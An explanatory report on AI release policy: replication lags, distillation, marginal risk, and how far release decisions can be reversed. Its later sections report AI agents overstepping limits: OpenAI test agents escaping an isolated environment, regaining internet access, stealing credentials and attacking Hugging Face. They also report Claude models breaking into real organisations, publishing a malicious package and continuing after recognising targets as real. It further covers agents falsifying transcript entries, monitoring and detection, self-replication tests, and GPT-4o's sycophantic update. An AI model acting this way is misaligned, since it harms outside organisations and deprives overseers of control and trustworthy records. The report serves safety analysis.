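A developer can guard every copy of a model's weights and still lose control of the capability if a rival builds an equivalent. A substitute is a model or technique that gives users roughly the same capability, and the replication lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it. Nobody can undo publication, but its main effect is to give others a capability sooner than they would otherwise have got it.

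In an earlier example, misuse of a published model caused 2 units of harm a month for fifty months, or 100 in total. If a rival would publish an equivalent model four months later anyway, the first developer's decision to publish adds only the first four months of harm, or 8 units. The benefits shrink too, because users would have had the rival's model after four months. If harms and benefits both arrive at a steady rate, a short lag reduces them in the same proportion and doesn't change which choice is better.

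This calculation leaves out the next generation of models. Rivals can study published weights and techniques and build on them. If a more dangerous successor arrives a month earlier as a result, the harm from that month also counts.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can pursue several routes to a match at once. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates together. As an invented example, suppose a rival's own research would produce a match at a rate of 0.3 a year, copying the model's answers at 0.4, theft at 0.1, and another company's open release at 0.7. The total is 1.5 a year, so the average wait is 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Preventing all theft would extend the wait to about eight and a half months, and stopping the copying as well would extend it to a year. Better security is worth having, but it can't add much delay while another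 company is likely to release a match openly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examines in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. It doubts that these companies make discoveries faster than the leaders, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed most of the important recent methods.

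Poorer companies can learn from the leaders even when the leaders publish nothing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company shows that something is possible, others put effort into doing it too. A developer that keeps its method secret but advertises the result still shows others what is possible, and it could avoid this only by keeping the result secret as well.

Researchers also gossip and change jobs, taking what they know with them. According to Epoch AI, job moves carry knowledge from small laboratories to large ones as well as the other way. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need to do any research, and a rival's open-weight release gives everyone a substitute the same day.

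### Distillation

Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token, which outsiders seldom see. People also use the term loosely for training on the stronger model's answers, which requires only the text that any customer receives.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI calculates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, that much text from a hosted model would cost $40,000. Anthropic has accused another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens.

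Distillation copies some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 92.8% on the mathematics test but only 49.1% on GPQA. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation lets a company approach the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It also expects companies will still need large-scale training by trial and error to build strong reasoning models.

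It is hard to tell how much a particular model owes to distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, but gave no public proof. According to the blogger ignacyr, Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, which was too little time to train such a model.

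Moonshot's reply is a good argument against the claim that Fable 5 was the main source, but it doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models or the use of Fable 5's answers late in training. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* concludes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

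If distillation is a major way for others to catch up, then hosted access also shortens the lag, even if the developer later ends that access. A company can reduce this risk by offering its best model only to selected customers, but then everyone else does not get the model's benefits.

### Four cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading material, so it published only a small version at first and larger ones in stages. Commey calls this the standard example of using time as a policy tool. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out 264 days after the announcement. But about ten weeks before that, in August 2019, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the same size. From then on, OpenAI's delay made no difference to anyone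 content with the replication.

GPT-3 took longer to match. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and sold hosted access, but kept the weights. By the end of 2021, several companies had trained models of similar size, mostly without publishing them. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate imitation, in May 2022, but researchers had to apply for the largest version. Secrecy about the design can't account for the delay, because OpenAI's paper had explained the basics. Few organisations could afford the training, and those that could had little reason to give their models away.

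Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing its general structure but not its detailed design or training methods. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day the team's paper came out.

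In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months. R1 spread the capability further than o1 had because anyone could download the weights, so OpenAI could no longer control who used such a model.

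These cases are a poor basis for an average, since they became public because somebody matched the model or technique. One that a laboratory has kept secret for five years would not be among them.

### Current estimates

Several groups now measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. They usually take an open model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first reached it.

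Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, showed open-weight models lagging by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an earlier estimate of about three months and a seven-month lag on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, which supports open models, based on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the newest general figure, which is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

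For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate from Epoch AI, using the newer GLM-5.3.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
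| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag range from 3 to 7 months and don't show a consistent trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap it measures has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure for cyberattacks is at the top of AISI's range, but the two use different tests.

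On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them.

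A recent lag between closed and open models also doesn't reliably predict the next one. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warns that its result doesn't show how soon open models will match them. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

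### Benchmark lags and technique lags

The lag on a test doesn't show how long a technique would stay secret. To match a capability, a rival has to work out how to produce it, which takes a time *D*, and then train a model, which takes a time *M*. If it does one after the other, the lag is

*L* = *D* + *M*.

Publishing the technique removes *D*, while publishing the weights removes both *D* and *M*. If a training run takes three months, Epoch AI's illustrative figure, and the total lag is four months, then *D* is one month, and publishing the technique speeds the rival up by only that month. For GPT-3, *D* was small and *M* made up most of the two years, so a two-year lag on a test would have been weak evidence that its technique was hard to discover.

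Some laboratories may work out a new technique quickly. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a detailed paper on o1 would have saved Anthropic at most about two weeks. A less experienced laboratory might have saved much more time.

Release dates also understate the lead of developers that hold back their strongest models. OpenAI, for example, had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. If a developer keeps a model private for three months and a rival releases a match four months after the model comes out, the rival may be seven months behind.

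The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in months or in index points. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The best score rises in uneven jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to different amounts of time.

Test scores can also make a rival look closer than it is in ordinary work. Epoch AI warns that developers may train distilled models with particular tests in mind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its scores. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because those models can do many of the same programming tasks as paid models.

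People with ordinary equipment wait longer for a model that matches the leading ones. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla compared models running on large hosted systems. On a general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer took up to a year to match the best models.

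None of the estimates in the table covers biology, where a mistaken release could do the most harm. AISI says its cyber results can't support conclusions about other abilities, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous biological skills would need a separate estimate for those skills.

### Marginal risk

The risk a release adds to what people could already do without it has become known as its marginal risk. According to Commey's summary, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the risk of an open model should be measured this way. They also argued that open models create both benefits and harms because users can customise them and developers can hardly monitor them.

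Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools and a 3% chance with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, so critics of an open release are wrong when they attribute the whole 3% to the model. A substitute also has to be good enough for the harmful task and available to the people who might attempt it, so defenders of a release are wrong when they treat the existence of any substitute as proof that the marginal risk is zero.

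Marginal risk is a weak test when many developers apply it in turn. If each publishes a model only 5% more dangerous than the best one available, each adds little risk, but after fifteen such releases the danger has doubled (1.05^15 is about 2.1). A group of developers could avoid this by measuring each release against a fixed starting point as well as against the best model available.

Shevlane and Dafoe examined the older question of whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Commey draws on two of the factors they listed: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can use it to put a fix in place. Publishing a software flaw can help because it lets people fix their systems, and economists have calculated how long researchers should wait before publishing so that the maker can prepare a fix. Publishing a model that helps with biological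 weapons has no equivalent benefit if no fix exists.

These factors can also apply to techniques. A laboratory should be more willing to publish a method that makes models safer than one that makes them better at attacks, even if rivals would discover both in six months. But many methods do both. Better reasoning, for example, helps a model find software flaws, an ability useful to both attackers and defenders.

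AI laboratories have become less open about their research since GPT-2, just as physicists and biologists have sometimes become less open about dangerous work. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Epoch AI finds that companies have moved both toward and away from releasing model weights. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next generation private, at least at first. Baidu moved toward open weights after DeepSeek published R1.

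It is unclear how much secrecy about methods slows rivals. They can do without a published paper if they know a result is possible, hire people who have achieved it or study a model's answers. But secrecy hurts people who lack these alternatives, such as academics who want to check a safety claim. Even the richest laboratories would lose something if everyone stopped publishing, since they still read academic research for ideas.

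### Who is delayed?

Commey observes that a restriction delays some people more than others. A government agency may be able to steal a model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't. Withholding a model could therefore slow defenders more than attackers.

In Commey's model, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate *λ*ₛ a year, and defenders at a rate *λ*_D. The average waits are 1/*λ*ₛ and 1/*λ*_D years. If future access counts for less than present access, at a discount rate *ρ*, the expected value of a group's time with the capability under restriction is

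*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Under restriction, a group's expected discounted time with the capability rises with *λ*, the rate at which the group gains access. Skilled attackers therefore get more of this time than defenders exactly when *λ*ₛ > *λ*_D. Commey's illustrative annual rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. With a discount rate of 0.35, the attackers' advantage equals about two months of access.

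Commey also calculates how much a release adds. A group has a 1 − e^(−*λt*) chance of finding a substitute by itself within *t* years, so publication helps it only in the remaining e^(−*λt*) of cases. At the rates above, this remainder after one year is 39% for skilled attackers and 50% for defenders, so publication adds more to the defenders' abilities if both groups find the model equally useful.

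This isn't enough to justify publishing. Amateur attackers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication helps them in nearly all cases. Attackers might also gain more from the model than defenders do, or do more damage with the same gain. The ordering can also reverse: if attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication would add almost four times as much to attackers as to defenders.

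A developer could instead give defenders early access and publish later. They gain a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish this work and *τ* the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

*P* = (*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*ₛ)) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*ₛ)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute, and the rest of the formula accounts for the deadline. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*λ*ₛ = 4) and the window lasts one year, so the chance of success is only 11%. Making the window permanent would barely help, because the fraction is only one in nine.

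With Commey's other illustrative rates, in which defenders need about five months and attackers about thirteen, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time, and a four-month window, the length of the lag on general tests, succeeds about half the time. The defenders' speed therefore matters at least as much as the length of the delay.

Commey then compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards produce the best result in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the policies work and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is best.

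The shares also depend heavily on how widely the inputs vary. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey uses narrow ranges, but in 32.3% with wide ranges, where open weights with safeguards lead by just one percentage point. The 43.6% figure is weak support for open release because it mostly reflects Commey's choice of ranges. The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs change the results. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases where amateur misuse is least harmful and 38.2% where it is most harmful, so the danger from amateurs deserves as much attention as the danger from spies.

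The model also assumes that the times at which attackers and defenders find substitutes are independent. That fits theft or distillation, but a rival's open release reaches both groups on the same day. If most substitutes arrive through open releases, attackers get less of a head start than the model implies, although they may still start using the released system sooner than defenders do.

### What a few months buy

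AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the strongest closed models. Mozilla's use of Mythos to repair Firefox shows that these defenders can do a lot in that time. But a repair protects people only after it reaches their computers. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's collection found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks after Mozilla published the code and before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A four-month delay does little for an organisation that takes a year to install updates. By Commey's formula, defenders who need two years on average have only a 13% chance of being ready in four months, even against the slower attackers.

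People in the industry disagree about who gains from such delays. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which is a reason both to delay and to help them during the delay. Delangue's argument is stronger for large software companies, which can repair a product for all its users.

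A delay of a few months is very short in biology, where defences can take years. If harm builds up steadily, a four-month delay still prevents four months of harm. But if the danger is a single catastrophic attack, the delay may only postpone it, unless someone uses the time to make the attack less likely to succeed.

The developer benefits more certainly from the delay, because it can charge for a capability that nobody else sells. Commey notes that the developer earns this income whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that wants its rivals to hold back for safety reasons should therefore be able to say which defenders will benefit and what they will finish during the delay. The same caution applies to companies that favour publication, since a free model can weaken a competitor's business while other people are harmed by any misuse.

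The measured lags cover companies that can train large models. Most criminals and small defenders can't, so they have to wait for someone else to publish one. Even for companies, the main obstacle may be computing power. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected shortages to last at least three years. Publishing the weights removes this obstacle, because a recipient needs only enough chips to run the model.

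This makes "others will soon match it" a weaker reason to publish weights than it seems. A rival that matches a model still has to decide whether to publish its own weights, and developers can influence that decision through agreements. In the earlier example, waiting was worthwhile only while a rival was less than 50% likely to release within the year, and an agreement lowers that likelihood.

An agreement to hold back a model works only until a capable developer outside it publishes an equivalent. Suppose one developer holds back, another member of the agreement would publish an equivalent after four months, and the nearest outsider would do so after twelve. If publication causes 2 units of harm a month, the developer prevents 8 units by holding back alone, and the whole group prevents 24 by holding back together. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of the strongest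 open-weight models, so an agreement among American developers alone would probably delay publication by only about the three to seven months in the table, and by less for a capability that a Chinese company had already matched. If the Chinese companies joined, the delay would last until another developer could afford to train such a model and chose to give it away.

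## Can an autonomous AI agent's actions be undone?

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or the internet, so it can alter other organisations' computers. The developer may be unable to reverse those changes, even if the model's weights never leave its servers.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders the wrong parts and emails the customer list to a supplier. The company can close the agent's account within a minute and may be able to cancel the order, but it can't undo the disclosure of the list. Shutting off the agent's access, which includes its account, running processes, computing power and passwords, doesn't reverse its effects on outside systems. An agent could also copy itself to machines the company doesn't control, and those copies would keep running after the original stopped.

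### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators have documented one case in detail, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in an environment it believed had no internet access.

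In August, OpenAI published a technical report with exact times. In a separate investigation for the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without authorisation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
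| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during training |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and take it offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face production server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take the last action that Hugging Face could recover |
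| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version of the research model |

Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI did. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons the researchers don't know, so it is unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack.

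### Shutting off access

An agent's access is the easiest part of its activity to reverse, and the developer can revoke much of it alone because the model runs on the developer's computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert and had blocked new ones by the next day. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI believed it had shut down every running version of the research model by 23 July, but it found one more on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

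Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff replaced stolen credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system. They also started replacing others as a precaution, so they didn't need to know exactly what the agents had taken. Other companies also had to act. OpenAI (2026) found that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and had to notify the services' owners.

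Agents can also regain access after a developer cuts it off. On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and took the compromised server offline. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again. On 13 July, agents stole a digital key from the rebuilt server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

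If a process has left working keys where another agent can find them, responders have to stop the process and also find those keys or replace everything the keys could open.

### Repairing the effects

Hugging Face had to repair its own servers, because stopping OpenAI's models would not have repaired them. By 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, it had rebuilt the affected machines and closed the flaws that let the agents in. A stolen password is also fairly easy to fix, because replacing it makes the stolen copy useless. These effects were reversible under the definition used earlier, since Hugging Face restored the same function within days.

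Copying information is harder to undo. Agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face can take down the public copies and OpenAI can delete its own, but it would be difficult to prove that nobody else downloaded the public copies first.

The known damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. They reached administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

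The agents' task probably explains much of this restraint. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Neither purpose required customers' data. An agent with a different task could have used the same access to delete files or sell secrets, so this case is weak evidence about how much harm would usually remain.

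Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents mentioned earlier, which Anthropic found by searching 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of real organisations that had no connection with the tests, although the models' prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data.

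Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers share Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Removing the package prevented new downloads but did not clean the 15 systems. Each system's owner would have to do that, and an owner who doesn't know about the package has no reason to look for it. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. Telling victims quickly is therefore part of reversing an agent's effects, because only they can change their passwords or check what is missing.

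### Why detection time matters most

The number of actions that agents take before someone stops them is roughly

*A* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₛ),

where *r* is the number of actions per hour, *t*ₙ is the time in hours that people take to notice, and *t*ₛ is the time they then take to stop the agents.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours, or about 163 an hour. At this rate, agents would take about 3,900 actions if people took a day to notice and stop them, and over 27,000 if it took a week. The rate was higher on 11 July, when agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

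These figures overstate the damage because most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). If a hypothetical 5% had succeeded, the agents would still have completed about 200 actions a day.

OpenAI took much longer to notice its agents than to respond. The alert came on 19 July, 276 hours after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests 5.6 hours later. Halving the detection time would have cut the total by 49%, while halving the response time would have cut it by only 1%.

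Damage can also grow faster than the number of actions. OpenAI found that agents went from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A company that notices such an attack within an hour may have to rebuild one machine, but if it notices the next morning, it may have to replace nearly every key it owns.

People can't monitor this much activity by themselves. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take one person more than 24 eight-hour days.

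OpenAI has therefore expanded its use of AI to monitor its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem within another 30 minutes. At the average rate of the July attack, agents could take 163 actions in that hour.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it improved its monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors rely on. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries,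 though all the falsification they saw was small-scale.

An alert helps only if someone understands it and has the authority to act. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. The company recognised the problem 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May.

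Anthropic took even longer to find some of its incidents. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July dated from April. Its first search missed a fourth, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this incident happened in January and that Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Faster detection would have let the victims repair their systems months earlier, but it would not have shortened most of these test runs, because they had presumably ended long before they were detected.

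### Will an agent stop itself?

If an agent recognises its own mistake and stops, no one else has to notice it first. The three Claude models in Anthropic's July disclosure behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then mistakenly concluded that the environment was a simulation. A newer research model stopped after identifying the target as real, but it had already broken in.

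Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. A month later, it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The later explanation is less reassuring, because fixing a test environment would not remove those tendencies. Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently.

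### Could an agent copy itself?

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents used outside computers as bases, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could end the agents' activity by shutting the models down. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself to outside systems in any of its three cases either. If an agent had installed a working copy of its model elsewhere, the result would have resembled a leak of the weights, except that the copy could have kept acting without anyone directing it.

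To replicate itself, an agent would have to obtain its weights, find computing power, set up the model and avoid being shut down. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of controlled tests of these abilities. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The models could copy weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

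That conclusion is old for such a fast-moving field, and the models of 2026 are much better at breaking into computers. Smaller improvements in each ability can also combine into a large overall change. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of the four stages has about a 6% chance of completing them all, but at 90% per stage, its overall chance is about 66%. Agents that can share discoveries may do better still, since one agent's solution to a difficult stage helps the rest.

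Success in a controlled test doesn't show that a copy would survive in the real world, where cloud companies close suspicious accounts and security teams look for intruders. The largest models would also be awkward to move and run. Kimi K3's published files are about 2,100 times larger than the biggest single file in OpenAI's timeline of the attack, which was 731 megabytes, and the model takes many specialised chips to run. These obstacles matter less for an agent that can use someone else's computers. The July agents obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's cloud accounts, though this doesn't show that those accounts could have run such a model.

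An agent built on an open-weight model could download its weights instead of having to steal them, and a small model might need only one ordinary server to run. Self-replication could therefore become a practical problem with less capable open-weight models before it does with the most advanced private ones.

### External access before public release

OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Agents had first reached the internet during training, over six weeks before the attack. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an internal research model. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access.

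A joint procedure that began only when a company proposed a public release would have missed all of these cases. Developers also could not have voted on the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI decided to allow it. OpenAI decided to test powerful models with reduced safeguards in an environment that it wrongly believed was secure. Other developers could have helped set the conditions for such a test, such as how to isolate the models and who must watch them.

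The unilateralist's curse can also apply to this choice. If several companies can each run a dangerous test alone, the one most confident in its own security will run it with the fewest precautions.

However, a vote on every test would be impractical. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Developers also need these tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, so delaying them creates safety risks. Common conditions for a whole class of tests would be much less burdensome, particularly if they covered only models that are good enough at hacking to escape the test environment.

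### What a developer can still stop alone

Developers stopped much of their own work after these incidents. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI blocked the test behind the July attack and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

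Each company could pause without its rivals' consent and resume later. The main drawback was delay, and OpenAI accepted that its stricter controls would slow its research. These pauses are good evidence that developers still control the models on their own servers, but stopping a model did not recover data or clean other people's computers.

A pause can also end too soon. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another.

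Competition makes a short pause more tempting, because a company that stays paused may fall behind. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so its own pause can't keep other companies' agents out of Hugging Face. Developers could reduce the pressure to keep pauses short by agreeing in advance on what each must fix before it resumes.

A developer should not need its rivals' agreement to shut down its agents. At the average rate of the July attack, waiting a day for approval would give the agents time for about 3,900 more actions.

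## Can a hosted model always be withdrawn?

Hosted access is the usual example of a reversible release. In three recent cases, withdrawal took from under five hours to more than six months, and the technology rarely caused the delay. A fourth model never reached the public.

| Model | Release | Withdrawal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI began a rollback on 28 April | About 24 hours |
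| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, restored it, and retired it on 13 February 2026 | 190 days from first removal to retirement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic suspended it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July | Under five hours from the government's order |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | OpenAI shelved it in September | No public use to end |

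### A bad update and a popular model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

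OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A limited trial protects the public only if the fault shows up in what the developer measures, and user approval may not reveal flattery because people often enjoy it.

Retiring GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of a second removal and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand if it includes people on free plans, who couldn't choose the model. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside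 their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages.

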